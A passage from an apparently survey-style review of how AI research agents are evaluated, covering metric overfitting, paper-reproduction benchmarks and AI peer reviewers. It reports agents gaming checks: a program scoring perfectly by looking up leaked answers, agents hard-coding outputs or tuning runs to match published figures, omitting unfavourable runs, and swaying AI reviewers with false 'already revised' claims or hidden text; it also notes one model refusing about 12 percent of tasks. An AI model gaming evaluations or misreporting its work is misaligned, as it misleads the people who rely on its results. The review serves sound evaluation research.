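Evidence that this happens to real research agents is weaker than one might expect. In MLE-bench, a set of data-science competitions from Kaggle, agents usually choose their final submission by its score on validation data. Earlier research found that choosing by the test score instead would have raised the share of runs that win a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points. He et al. cite this gap as a warning that progress on a reused score may not carry over. But part of the gap is probably unavoidable, because choosing by test score also rewards luck on the test set.

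To investigate the cause, Hambardzumyan and colleagues gave the agents 80 percent of the labelled data for training and hid the labels of the rest. They used 10 percent to compute the scores that guided the search, and the remaining 10 percent only to choose the final submission. With this setup, AIRA2's average percentile rank against human competitors rose from 71.8 after 24 hours to 76.0 after 72 hours. When the agents split the data and reported the scores themselves, the average stayed between 56 and 57.

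Selecting submissions using the untouched third portion made almost no difference, whereas it should have yielded clearly better ones if the agents had overfitted the second portion. The researchers conclude that the trouble in earlier systems came mainly from noise, such as data splits that changed between runs and bugs that produced perfect scores. Foster and colleagues used the same arrangement, and their results fit this conclusion. On AIRS-Bench, an idealised agent that always picked the candidate with the best validation score averaged 0.748, compared with 0.759 for one that picked by test score.

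Slow experiments may explain part of this. On the heavier MLE-bench tasks, an agent with one GPU evaluates only about one to 20 candidates a day, so it has few scores to learn from. Faster experiments would give it more scores and make overfitting easier, and Hambardzumyan and colleagues expect that real overfitting could appear as agents get more computing power.

### Separate signals for search and for the verdict

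He and colleagues want research agents to get more feedback during the search but have less access to the final test. They draw on fuzz testing, which finds bugs by running a program on huge numbers of altered inputs. Most inputs don't crash anything, so crashes alone give a fuzzer little guidance. Modern fuzzers therefore also record coverage, meaning which parts of the code each input reached. An input that reaches new code is worth altering further, even if nothing crashed. Coverage guides the search, but only a separate check for crashes and errors establishes that a bug exists.

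In research, the counterpart of coverage would be an easy-to-compute signal that an experiment had made progress, for example by ruling out an explanation or finding where a law stops holding. The agent would use this signal to choose its next experiment, so the signal has to track real progress even when the agent tries to maximise it. A separate validator would decide which results count as discoveries, using data that the agent could not repeatedly consult during its search.

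He and colleagues tried this in the simulated physics worlds. After each experiment, the agent saw how poorly its current law fit the data collected so far, relative to the noise, and which ranges of settings it had explored. It had to respond to both before continuing.

One world contained three hidden kinds of particle. Without the readings, the agent tried twelve laws and submitted one that met the benchmark's threshold for predicting motion, but its explanation scored only 0.4 out of 1. With the readings, the agent noticed in the fourth round that the misfit was far too large to be noise. It then tested whether the kinds of particle carried different charges, instead of collecting more of the same data. Its final explanation scored 1.0, and its prediction error was ninety times smaller.

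He and colleagues present this single pair of runs as an existence proof. It doesn't establish their broader claim that feedback, rather than the ability to generate ideas, is the central bottleneck in automated research. They propose three controlled comparisons that could establish it. These would test whether a progress signal predicts validated results, whether following that signal produces more validated results than repeated sampling for the same money, and whether protected validation reduces false discoveries.

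The protection is also incomplete, because the validator in their design still returns a high-level verdict to the search, though never a score. The coin-flip agent used no more information than that, only whether each set of guesses had scored above or below 50 percent. Giving enough verdicts on the same data will make the validator unreliable too, so the design also needs a limit on the number of verdicts or a supply of fresh data.

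Nobody has yet found a research signal as dependable as code coverage is in fuzzing, and even there, the tool with the most coverage does not always find the most bugs. He et al. also restrict their proposal to problems that someone has already defined. An agent that changed the question halfway through would have no fixed record to measure its progress against.

### When the number is the goal

Despite these faults, metrics have a strong record. Lupidi and colleagues note that benchmarks have driven much of the rapid progress in machine learning, and they cite the current crisis in peer review as a reason not to rely on human judgment instead. Foster and colleagues note that agents have advanced fastest in areas such as coding and mathematics, where a program can check an answer quickly and accurately.

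In some of these areas, a better score is itself the discovery. An agent called ALE-Agent came 21st in a live programming contest that ranked more than 1,000 participants by how well their programs solved an optimisation problem. If a program finds a shorter delivery route, that is an improvement regardless of the agent's reasons for trying it. For a rideshare company that wants more accurate forecasts, a combination of eight networks that nobody can explain is a success if it lowers the error on test data that resemble the demand the company will face.

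Much of applied machine learning is like this, and for such work many of the objections above matter little. A gain is useful even if it is unexplained, and choosing a well-prepared pretrained model is good engineering. Leaked answers remain a problem, because a program that looks up the answers to old questions is useless on new ones. A bank could not have used the perfect score on FinQA to predict how well the program would analyse the bank's own financial reports, and the researchers found out how the score was achieved only by reading the code.

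## Reproducing published results and rediscovering known findings

An agent can get a better score even if its explanation is wrong or its experiment is unsound. When researchers have already answered a question, evaluators can also give the agent that question, hold back part of the answer and compare the agent's result with the published one. Judging whether the agent reached the known result by a valid route is much easier than judging whether it did good science.

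What agreement with the published result means depends on how much the agent receives at the start.

| Task | The agent receives | What a match shows |
|---|---|---|
| Rerunning | The paper, its code and its data | The released files produce the published numbers |
| Reimplementing | The paper, without its code | The result comes out again when someone else builds the experiment |
| Retesting on new data | The paper and one of its claims | The claim holds beyond the original sample |
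| Rediscovery | The research question, without the method or conclusion | The agent can design an experiment that leads to the finding |

Researchers usually call rerunning and reimplementing "reproduction" and keep "replication" for new data, though some benchmarks mix the two words.

### Rerunning the original code

CORE-Bench, a benchmark from 2024, tests whether an agent can rerun the code of a published paper. The agent gets the paper's code and data, has to make the code work and then answers questions about the output. A program checks whether the numbers fall within an accepted range. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) reports that the best score on the hardest tasks rose from 21 percent in 2024 to 78 percent with a model from late 2025. The benchmark's maintainers have declared it solved.

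*ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Soós and colleagues, 2026) points out that all 90 papers in CORE-Bench are reproducible. The benchmark can therefore measure how often an agent confirms a good result, but not how often it would accept a bad one.

Outside benchmarks, reruns often uncover problems. Singh, Reyes Retana Torre and Jones (2026), in *AI is writing more research code*, report that only one in five code packages reproduces as submitted when their World Bank team checks it. Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, had a language model rerun 4,452 packages from five economics journals, and it flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices (78 percent). However, a mismatch in an appendix table may not affect the article's main claim.

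A successful rerun is also weak evidence that a result is correct. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (Brodeur et al., 2026), an audit led by the Institute for Replication, examined 110 articles from leading journals that require authors to share data and code. It reproduced the published results 85 percent of the time, but also found coding errors in about a quarter of the articles (26, by Singh and colleagues' count). Some datasets contained many duplicate observations, and some code mislabelled who had received the treatment under study or fitted a different statistical model from the one in the article.

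At least nine articles with coding errors must have passed the rerun, even if every article that failed it also had such an error. A rerun repeats these errors, just as it would have repeated the faulty split in the urgent-message study. Not all of the errors changed a conclusion, but Brodeur et al. think their count of errors is too low because many packages left out the raw data and the code that cleaned it.

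The auditors also tried reasonable changes to the analysis, such as different control variables or a different sample. Of the originally statistically significant estimates, 72 percent stayed significant and kept the same direction. When the auditors changed the outcome measure, only 45 percent did.

The pattern is similar when agents write the code themselves. Singh and colleagues cite a benchmark of econometric tasks in which letting agents run and revise their code raised the share of correct results from 79 to 97 percent. In every remaining failure, the code ran with no sign of a problem but returned wrong numbers.

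### Rebuilding a study from its paper

PaperBench, released in 2025, requires agents to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers with code they write themselves, so they cannot inherit bugs from the original code. Its rubrics break each paper into a tree of requirements, with 8,316 in all across the papers. A judge model marks each lowest-level requirement as passed or failed, and weighted averages combine the marks into a single score. If a rubric gave half its weight to writing the code, a quarter to running it and a quarter to matching the results, an agent with perfect code that never ran would score 50 percent.

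In early 2025, the best agent scored 27 percent on a subset of PaperBench where human researchers scored 41 percent. Gusev and Bernal Neira found no later result by September 2026, so the comparison is mainly of historical interest. A cheaper version, Code-Dev, is still in use, and *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) used it to test newer models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Code-Dev skips the reproduction run and grades only the written code, so even a perfect score would not show that the code reproduces the published result.

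*PaperBenchX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) grades only what the agent's code produces when someone else runs it. The benchmark, released in October 2026, has 93 tasks in 12 research areas, including antennas, photonics, chemistry, materials science, biology and robotics. Each task concerns one claim from one paper. The agent gets the paper, a specification of what to reproduce, and the simulator or other software that the field uses. It has 4 to 72 hours to deliver a package that runs the whole experiment from a single command.

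The evaluators then delete all of the agent's outputs, restore only the package in a fresh environment, and run the command without internet access. Only what this run generates counts as evidence. Copying the paper's numbers into a results file earns no credit, because the rubric also requires the raw simulator output and the analysis that derives each number from it.

The rubrics contain 3,168 criteria in total, with a median of 38 per task. Criterion *i* gets a score *sᵢ* between 0 and 1 and has a weight *wᵢ*, and the weights for a task add up to 1. The task score is

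R = Σ wᵢsᵢ

A task counts as fully reproduced if R is above 0.9. Each criterion belongs to one of three stages, and a stage's score is the weight earned divided by the weight available in that stage.

One task is to simulate how light reflects from a stack of thin layers with slots cut through it. A modelling criterion checks that the simulated stack has the six layers and full-depth slots that the paper describes. An execution criterion checks that the simulator really ran and left raw data and logs. The validation criteria check whether the incoming and outgoing power balance, whether the resonances agree with an independent calculation, and whether the result remains stable at finer resolution.

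Wu and colleagues tested ten combinations of a model and a harness on all 93 tasks. All values below are percentages.

| Agent | Average task score | Fully reproduced | Modelling | Execution | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.08 | 13.98 | 72.72 | 69.35 | 52.76 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 58.17 | 12.90 | 71.00 | 69.92 | 51.06 |
| HY3 (lowest of the ten) | 27.53 | 2.15 | 36.83 | 40.59 | 19.67 |
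| Average of all ten | 49.26 | 8.60 | 62.73 | 61.83 | 42.91 |

The best agent fully reproduced 13 of the 93 tasks. At least one of the ten agents fully reproduced 22, and none fully reproduced the other 71. Average results by field ranged from 34 percent for radio-frequency filters to 84 percent for materials science. Fable 5.1 refused about 12 percent of the tasks, and its figures include another Claude model's attempts at those.

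Validation was the weakest stage for every agent. In 304 attempts, an agent scored at least 80 percent on both modelling and execution, but only 53 of those attempts counted as full reproductions. One task was to reproduce a paper on an eight-element smartphone antenna. Claude Opus 5 ran detailed simulations that settled to stable answers, and GPT-6 Astra produced a simulation that the evaluators could replay. Neither agent matched the paper's central result, which was how little of the signal the antenna reflects at its operating frequency. GPT-6 Astra had recorded one critical length as a reference value but never used it in the model, so the software correctly simulated an antenna that differed from the paper's.

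"Validation" has a narrower meaning in this benchmark than in general discussions of research agents. It covers the final analysis and whether the numbers support the claim, so an early modelling mistake can lower the score again at the end, and part of the gap between stages comes from earlier errors. The scores also don't show whether an agent noticed that its result was off. But the agents had the paper's reported values and could have checked their results against them before submitting.

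An agent that can see the published values may also adjust its experiment until its numbers match them. Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026), in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, avoid this by blacking out the figure that the agent has to reproduce. Their judge model compares the agent's result with the original figure. It also inspects the agent's files and can rerun the code to check that the experiment tests what the paper describes and that the agent did not cheat. The researchers used these grades to train a fairly small model, Faraday, to direct a coding agent running on GPT-5.5. On papers from fields that Faraday was not trained on, the judge preferred Faraday to GPT-5.5 alone and to Claude Opus 4.8 on 60 percent of tasks. Faraday was more likely to build the mechanism behind a claim instead of hard-coding the output. The same kind of judge graded Faraday in training and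 in this evaluation, but human experts also preferred its work in cases where the judge did.

An agent can also fail to reproduce a result because the paper left out details. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) gave agents descriptions of the methods in 48 social-science papers whose results humans had already reproduced. The agents never saw the papers, the code or the results. They recovered most of the findings, and the researchers traced each remaining discrepancy either to an agent's mistake or to details missing from the paper. A workflow that rejected every claim an agent failed to reproduce would therefore reject some sound claims because their papers were incomplete.

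### Testing a claim on new data

For ReplicatorBench, Nguyen and colleagues collected 39 claims from the social and behavioural sciences that human teams had retested on new data, using success criteria written in advance. Twenty met the criteria and 19 did not, so an agent has to reject about half of the claims to do well.

The agent first extracts the details of the claim and searches the web for suitable new data. It then plans and runs the analysis, compares the outcome with the criteria, and gives a verdict. A failed search would make the later steps fail too, so the benchmark supplies the data for them. GPT-5 found all the required sources for only three of the 19 studies whose data were available online.

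| Model | Execution score | Interpretation score | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.1 | 91.3 | 76.9% |
| o3 | 95.2 | 94.5 | 66.7% |
| GPT-4o | 80.5 | 82.3 | 61.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 69.1 | 87.0 | 48.7% |

GPT-5 and o3 were equally good at running the analysis, but o3 gave the wrong verdict on a third of the claims. Always giving the same verdict would have been right for about half of them. The interpretation score is based on 13 items in the agent's write-up, so an agent can earn most of the points and still get the verdict wrong.

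Translating the original code into Python, which the agents handle better than languages such as R, often allowed more analyses to run. It also introduced errors that changed the numbers and sometimes the verdict.

With only 39 claims, the verdict rates are imprecise. GPT-5's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 62 to 87 percent, and newer models may do better. But the design is the right way to measure rejection, and testing current agents on a larger set would be useful.

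### Rediscovery from the question alone

FIRE-Bench withholds the method as well as the answer. Wang and colleagues built its 30 main tasks from 30 papers on the behaviour of language models, published at leading conferences in 2024 and 2025. For each paper, a model made a research-problem tree, with the paper's broad question at the root and narrower questions branching off it. Each leaf is a specific experiment with its data, method and measure, tied to a figure or table.

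The benchmark's designers picked the leaf behind one of the paper's main results and moved up one level, because giving the agent the leaf itself would have turned the task into reimplementation. The agent receives the question at the higher level, the datasets and the way to measure success, but not the experimental design or the conclusion.

One task comes from *Lost in the Middle*, a 2024 paper about how well language models use long inputs. The agent has to find out how a model's accuracy depends on where the relevant document appears among several. *Lost in the Middle* reports a U-shaped curve, with accuracy highest when the relevant document comes first or last and lowest when it is in the middle. A reasonable experiment would move the same document through every position and measure accuracy at each.

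Suppose an agent tests only the first half of the positions. Its code runs without error, and it concludes that accuracy is high at the start and falls steadily the later the document appears. To grade this, a judge model splits both conclusions into individual claims and looks for matches. The published finding contains three claims (high at the start, high at the end, lowest in the middle), and the agent made two, of which one matches. Precision is the share of the agent's claims that match, here 1/2. Recall is the share of the published claims that the agent found, here 1/3. The F1 score combines them:

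F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This gives 0.40, or 40 on the benchmark's 0–100 scale. F1 is low if either precision or recall is low, so an agent gains little by making a hundred claims in the hope that some match, or by making only one safe claim.

The best of the four agents, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, averaged 46.7. Codex with GPT-5 averaged 41.9, and the other two scored lower. Claude Code's precision was 52.1, so nearly half of the claims it chose to keep in its final conclusions did not match the published findings.

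Results also varied between runs of the same agent on the same task. On a task about whether models can detect that they are being tested, Claude Code averaged 66.7 over three runs with a standard deviation of 47.1, which is consistent with two perfect runs and one that scored zero. One good run is therefore poor evidence that an agent can answer a question reliably.

Wang and colleagues compared the automatic grader with human judgments on a third of the reference instances. The grader had a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.86. This suggests that it rarely credits a wrong claim but misses about one correct claim in seven. The agents' scores may therefore be slightly too low, but the missed claims would not explain an average below 50.

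A model read the full logs and assigned each error to planning, implementation, execution or drawing the conclusion, and the researchers reviewed its decisions. Most failures were classified as errors in planning or drawing conclusions, and this held for all four agents. In one task, the original study had tested whether a model's medical predictions change with a patient's race. Its researchers removed every racial cue from the clinical notes and then added back a single label, so that nothing else differed. The agents added labels to notes that still contained other cues, so their programs ran but couldn't isolate the effect of race. Two of the agents scored zero on every run.

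This breakdown depends partly on the kind of task. The 30 papers needed little computing, but on a set of heavier neural-network tasks, implementation and execution became the main source of failure. The breakdown also counts departures from the original method as planning errors, which makes the published design the standard for good planning.

The agents ran mostly in August 2025, so the scores are little guide to what current models can do. Progress since then has been fast. On Terminal-Bench Science, a set of 70 tasks from real research workflows, Gusev and Bernal Neira list Claude Opus 4.8 at 10 percent and GPT-6 Astra at 65 percent. The finding that agents are better at running experiments than at drawing correct conclusions from them has held up better than the scores, since PaperBenchX found a similar gap with much newer models in other fields.

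### Answers in the training data

A model may have read the paper whose finding it is supposed to rediscover. Wang and colleagues checked for this by comparing each model's performance on papers published before and after its training data ended, within groups of similar difficulty. GPT-5 did better on the older papers when the tasks were of medium difficulty (44.5 against 23.1) but worse when they were hard (22.6 against 31.0). No group had more than eight tasks, so the comparison could have detected only a large effect.

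They also argue that remembering a finding doesn't help much, because the agent still has to write code, run it and draw a conclusion from the output. But the grader reads only the conclusion, so an agent that remembers the U-shape could report it regardless of its own data. It might also stop looking for mistakes once its results match what it remembers.

*Reconstruction* (2026) uses larger samples to test a related task, recovering a paper's research idea from its bibliography. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 15.4 on papers dated up to the end of January 2026 and 12.0 on later ones. The gap was widest in materials science (18.5 against 11.2) and almost absent in machine learning, the field of FIRE-Bench (8.3 against 8.1). The model may have remembered the older papers, though the newer ones could also be harder.

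Rerunning an agent's experiment in a clean environment protects against copied answers better than keeping the answers secret. In PaperBenchX, the agent can read the answer in the paper, but it must still deliver an experiment that produces that answer when the evaluators run it. The developers also keep 81 of the 93 tasks private, which should stop future models from learning those solutions in training.

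### Valid designs that disagree with the reference

An agent might also lose points for a good experiment that reaches a different answer from the published one. Wang and colleagues sorted the claims that failed to match and found that between 4.5 and 10.9 percent, depending on the agent, were plausible alternatives that the original results did not support. Most of the others contradicted the published finding or were unrelated to the question. Accepting every plausible alternative as correct would raise Claude Code's precision only from about 52 to 57.

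But a claim that contradicts the paper is wrong only if the paper is right. In the audit by Brodeur et al., 28 percent of the significant estimates lost their significance or reversed direction under reasonable changes to the analysis. An agent that made equally reasonable choices in those fields would often disagree with the published result without having made a mistake. The figure does not carry over directly to experiments on language models, but it shows that a published finding is an imperfect standard for judging an agent's results. Agents have also begun to check published findings. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe one that attempted calculations from 111 computational-physics papers and raised substantive concerns about roughly two fifths of them.

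Evaluators can reduce the problem by deciding in advance which other methods they will accept. For PaperBenchX, experts listed valid alternatives for each task, ran a reference solution and had two other experts review the criteria. This took about ten hours per task, so it is hard to do for thousands of papers.

### From known findings to new claims

The hardest objection to answer is that rediscovery differs from research. In rediscovery, someone has already chosen an answerable question, picked suitable data and made sure the experiment is affordable. The agent can also assume there is something to find. Many ideas fail in real research, so an agent has to be able to report that an effect does not exist. FIRE-Bench and CORE-Bench hardly test this ability, because nearly all of their material comes from studies that succeeded.

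An agent's failures on known findings are a warning about its work on new questions. When an agent makes a false claim about a question with a published answer, the grader catches it by looking up the answer. A new question has no published answer to check against, so a similar false claim would go into the manuscript unless some other check stopped it.

Agents that reproduce papers poorly may still do good new work. Gusev and Bernal Neira set groups of agents to work on open problems in optimisation and physical science. The agents mostly ran GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, the two models that led PaperBenchX while fully reproducing only about one paper in seven. The researchers found no major scientific error in the part of the output they had checked, but they estimate that a full review would take months. Some of the new results were proofs that a computer could verify line by line,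 a much stronger check than any available for an antenna simulation.

Known findings may be most useful for measuring how well a lab's own checks work. A lab could mix unmarked retested claims, some that held up and some that failed, into the claims its agents are assessing, instead of planting faults in manuscripts. The verdicts would give an estimate of how often the agents accept claims that failed and how often they reject claims that held up. ReplicatorBench has 19 failed claims that could be used this way, but that is too few for a precise estimate. If the agents accepted two of the 19, the true false acceptance rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 33 percent.

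## Reviewing the paper alone

When a question has no published answer, peer review is the usual check on a new result. Reviewers read the manuscript, list its strengths and weaknesses, and recommend accepting or rejecting it, usually without opening the code or logs. Language models now review papers too. The largest deployment so far was at AAAI-26, an AI conference that added one AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers.

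### From manuscript to verdict

The AI Scientist reviews its own papers as a last step, using the Automated Reviewer described in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026). A program extracts the text of the PDF and passes it to o4-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, together with the reviewer guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The model returns scores for soundness, presentation and contribution, an overall score from 1 to 10, lists of strengths and weaknesses, and a decision to accept or reject. It does this five times with the same prompt, and the reviews differ because the model picks its words partly at random. The same model then takes the role of area chair, the senior reviewer who weighs the others' opinions, and merges the five reviews into one verdict.

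The reviewer never sees the experiment, so its soundness score can only reflect whether the method as described would support the conclusion. In one paper, The AI Scientist wrote that its experiments ran on V100 graphics cards. They actually ran on H100s, and the agent had no way to know this. The mistake is harmless, but nobody could have caught it, or an invented accuracy figure, from the manuscript alone.

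The manuscript is also the part of a study that an agent can change most easily, since rewording a paragraph takes seconds and running a fair baseline takes computing time. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that three agents all spent most of their time on experiments, and that a complete paper cost about $9. If a reviewer of the urgent-message study worried about lucky runs, the agent could add a paragraph about robustness without rerunning anything. It could also leave out the other nineteen runs with no extra work.

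Human authors can do the same. But Gusev and Bernal Neira point out that every publication system assumes the author has already checked the work and takes responsibility for it, so that review is a second check. When agents write papers faster than their operators can read them, the work reaches the reviewer unchecked.

### The AI Scientist at a workshop

Yamada and colleagues first tested the Automated Reviewer on human-written papers, comparing its decisions with past decisions at ICLR. Their main measure was balanced accuracy, which averages the share of accepted papers that the reviewer also accepts and the share of rejected papers that it also rejects. The Automated Reviewer reached 69 percent on papers from 2017 to 2024 and 66 percent on papers from 2025, which the model could not have seen in training. For a human comparison, they used a NeurIPS 2021 experiment in which the organisers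 sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. One committee, judged against the other, also reached 66 percent.

The Automated Reviewer and the human committee had similar averages but erred in opposite directions. On the 2025 papers, the Automated Reviewer accepted 83 percent of the papers that ICLR had accepted, but also 52 percent of those it had rejected. The human committee accepted only 48 percent of the papers the other committee accepted, and 17 percent of those it rejected. A workflow that must filter out weak papers needs to accept few of the rejected ones, and the Automated Reviewer accepted them at about three times the human committee's rate.

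In 2025, with the organisers' consent, the team submitted three of The AI Scientist's papers to an ICLR workshop on the limits of deep learning. The workshop's reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers under review were AI-generated, but not which ones. One of the three papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the average acceptance threshold. The organisers said they would very likely have accepted it, but the team withdrew it, as planned for any AI-generated paper. The other two papers did not meet the acceptance threshold.

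Three reviewers who did not know a machine had written the paper rated it about as highly as an ordinary accepted workshop paper. The workshop accepted 70 percent of submissions, compared with 32 percent at the main conference. If each submission had a 70 percent chance of acceptance, at least one out of three would be accepted 97 percent of the time. Yamada and colleagues' own reviewers thought one of the papers met the workshop's standard and none met the main conference's.

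People had also filtered the work before it reached the workshop. For the successful paper, they chose one of 25 ideas, one of eight experiments and one of 24 drafts. They checked that the code ran and matched the hypothesis, and that the citations and figures were in order. Yamada and colleagues note that the system would have produced the same three papers without this filtering, along with many worse ones. That is a fair point about whether the system can write such a paper, but the share of its papers that would pass remains unknown. Because of the filtering, the workshop reviewers also saw only papers whose code people had already inspected.

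*Nature* published the team's account of the system in 2026. Human researchers wrote that article about the system itself, so its publication is not a second endorsement of the workshop paper's finding. The article also reports that The AI Scientist's papers improved steadily as the underlying models did. The Automated Reviewer produced the scores behind this trend, so better writing may account for some of the improvement.

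### How much a favourable verdict tells us

The Stanford Agentic Reviewer is a public tool that scores manuscripts on ICLR's scale from 0 to 10. Zhang and colleagues used it on 117 papers written by agents. To interpret its scores, they also ran it on 200 human submissions to ICLR 2025, half accepted and half rejected.

The tool's scores averaged 5.59 for accepted papers and 5.34 for rejected ones, a gap of 0.25 points. Human reviewers' scores for the same papers averaged 6.54 and 5.02, a gap of 1.52. Part of the human gap exists because those scores helped decide which papers ICLR accepted. Still, the tool's gap is small compared with the spread of its scores, which had a standard deviation of 0.59 in the accepted group and 0.75 in the rejected group. If the scores follow bell curves, a random accepted paper would outscore a random rejected one only about 60 percent of the time.

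The tool does not recommend acceptance or rejection, so Zhang and colleagues read all 200 reviews and labelled each as favourable or not. Reviews were favourable for 76 percent of the accepted papers and 52 percent of the rejected ones. These two figures can serve as *a* and *b* in the formula for what a passed check tells us, with human acceptance standing in for soundness. ICLR 2025 accepted about 32 percent of submissions, so the chance that humans accepted a paper with a favourable review is

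0.32 × 0.76 / (0.32 × 0.76 + 0.68 × 0.52) ≈ 0.41

A favourable review therefore raises the chance of acceptance from 32 to 41 percent, and an unfavourable one lowers it to 19 percent. With only 100 papers in each group, the 41 percent could plausibly be from 36 to 46 percent. The same calculation applies to the other reviewers.

| Reviewer | Favours accepted papers | Favours rejected papers | Chance of acceptance after a favourable verdict |
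|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Agentic Reviewer (ICLR 2025) | 76% | 52% | 41% |
| Automated Reviewer (ICLR 2025) | 83% | 52% | 43% |
| A second human committee (NeurIPS 2021) | 48% | 17% | 57% |

The last column assumes a 32 percent acceptance rate in every row. The human row comes from a different conference and year, so only the large difference between it and the AI rows means much.

A favourable verdict is even weaker evidence if an agent can submit several drafts. If it submitted two and the tool judged them independently, 77 percent of the papers that humans would reject would get at least one favourable review. Among all papers with a favourable review, the share that humans would accept would fall from 41 to 37 percent. Two drafts of one paper will usually get similar reviews, so the actual drop would be smaller, but an agent can write many more than two drafts, as The AI Scientist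 did when it wrote 24 for a single paper.

Human acceptance is a noisy standard too. In the NeurIPS experiment, one committee accepted 206 of 764 papers, and the other accepted only 99 of those 206. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, examined 36,464 submissions to ICLR 2027 with three reviews each and found a correlation of 0.20 between one reviewer's rating and the average of the other two, where 0 means no relation and 1 means they rank the papers in the same order. Even a perfect judge of soundness would often disagree with such decisions. Conferences also reject sound papers for being unoriginal, so the 41 percent is the chance that a paper is accepted, which differs from the chance that it is correct.

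*How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026), a study of finance papers, partly separates these qualities. It reports that GPT-4o's verdicts on papers from two 2024 meetings predicted which ones the top three finance journals published within two years. A rise of one standard deviation in the model's score was associated with a 44 percent higher chance of publication. The model's ratings of correctness and exposition predicted publication, while its ratings of originality and significance added nothing. A validator needs to judge correctness, but an agent can improve a paper's exposition without doing any more science.

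### The same paper, a different verdict

The share of papers that an AI reviewer accepts depends heavily on the model. Guo had 20 models review submissions to ICLR 2027 before the conference made its decisions. On the main sample, Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, put 82 percent of papers on the accept side of the rating scale, while Claude Opus 5.5, released that September, put 12 percent there. The share fell by 52 percentage points between the two versions on 183 randomly drawn submissions, and by 53 points between two Gemini models on 60 submissions. Telling both Opus versions that the conference accepts about 30 percent of papers did not narrow the gap, which was 79 points.

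The two Opus versions agreed much better on which papers were stronger, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.73. AI rankings also agreed with human reviewers at least as well as another human's ranking did. On 99 submissions, Opus 5.5's ranking had a correlation of 0.44 with the average of two human reviewers, compared with 0.23 for a third human. Two OpenAI models had similar leads on 119 submissions. The samples are small enough that the true advantage could be zero.

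So an AI reviewer's ranking is more stable than its verdict. If a lab keeps every manuscript rated 3 or higher, its false acceptance rate could change drastically when the provider updates the model. Guo recommends rechecking any such threshold against human decisions for each version. Keeping a fixed share of the top-ranked manuscripts would avoid this problem, but the lab would then keep some manuscripts even if the whole batch were bad.

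The wording of the prompt also matters. Yamada and colleagues tested adding one instruction to the prompt for a single o4-mini review. With the standard prompt, the reviewer accepted 45 percent of the papers that humans had rejected. An instruction encouraging acceptance in doubtful cases raised this to 88 percent, and one encouraging rejection lowered it to 18 percent. With the strict prompt, the reviewer also rejected 41 percent of the papers that humans had accepted, up from 15 percent with the standard one. The team saw no meaningful improvement and kept the standard prompt, but the strict one looks better for a filter. Humans had accepted about 35 percent of the papers in the test. By the formula, these papers would make up 64 percent of those that pass with the strict prompt and 50 percent with the standard one.

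Information about a paper's history can have as large an effect. Torres (2026), in *No. 034* of the newsletter *The Hallway Track*, reports an experiment by Bastien Le Guellec and Su Hwan Kim in which four models reviewed 200 published papers. Telling the models in one added sentence that the manuscript had already been revised once raised the overall acceptance rate from 4 to 18 percent, and Gemini 3.7 Flash's rate from 15.5 to 68.5 percent. The papers themselves had not changed. Reviewers have some reason to favor a revised paper, since journals rarely accept a first version, but an agent could claim in a cover letter that its paper had been revised whether or not it was true.

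Text hidden in a manuscript can also sway AI reviewers, a weakness that *Beyond Imitation* (2026) tests for.

Hamroun (2026), in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, had four models review 200 articles published that year in journals such as *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. Of the 800 reviews, 605 recommended major revision or rejection. This proportion doesn't measure false rejections, because good journals ask for changes to most of the papers they eventually publish. But it ranged from 17.5 percent for one model to 100 percent for another, which makes the second model useless as a filter.

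### Finding planted errors

Researchers can avoid the noise in human decisions by planting errors in papers and checking whether a review mentions them. When Hamroun put one methodological or statistical flaw into each of 200 articles, four models each found between 17.0 and 60.5 percent of the flaws.

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, ran a more detailed test on 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers. They made four copies of each paper, left one clean and inserted up to four errors in each of the others: one in the mathematics, one in the numbers, one in a citation and one general error, such as a method that doesn't match the results. The errors ranged from subtle (a flipped sign on a minor term) to blatant (percentages that add up to more than 100). A panel of three models judged whether each review had found the errors, of which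 there were 357 in all.

| Reviewer | Errors found, astrophysics | Errors found, machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, one-sentence prompt | 60.5% | 63.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one-sentence prompt | 36.7% | 43.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one-sentence prompt | 11.9% | 11.1% |
| GPT-5.5, detailed prompt | 61.3% | 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, detailed prompt | 53.3% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, detailed prompt | 37.3% | 51.1% |
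| Skepthical | 70.6% | 76.7% |
| Stanford Agentic Reviewer | 40.7% | not tested |

In both fields, the best and worst models differed by about 50 percentage points in the share of errors they found when given the same one-sentence request for a referee report. A detailed 978-line prompt helped the weaker models most. The Stanford tool reads only the first 15 pages, and some of the papers were longer, so some errors may have been on pages it didn't read. Two small open models trained specifically for reviewing found less than 3 percent of the errors.

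Skepthical, the researchers' own system, has separate modules that run calculations, check equations with algebra software, and download cited papers to see whether they support what the manuscript says about them. In astrophysics, it found 47 percent of the citation errors, while no other reviewer found more than 27 percent. Claude Code, a general-purpose agent, had the same instructions and could also download papers, but according to its logs it never did. Requiring the downloads gave no clear advantage in machine learning, where the models seem to know the literature better.

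The benchmark defines the false-alarm rate as the share of a reviewer's objections that are clearly wrong. Most systems stayed below 10 percent, although objections to the mathematics were much less reliable. But a correct objection is not necessarily a reason to reject a paper. Skepthical raised 106 objections to the 15 clean astrophysics papers, about seven per paper, and only three were clearly wrong. A workflow that rejected every paper with a valid objection would reject nearly every paper.

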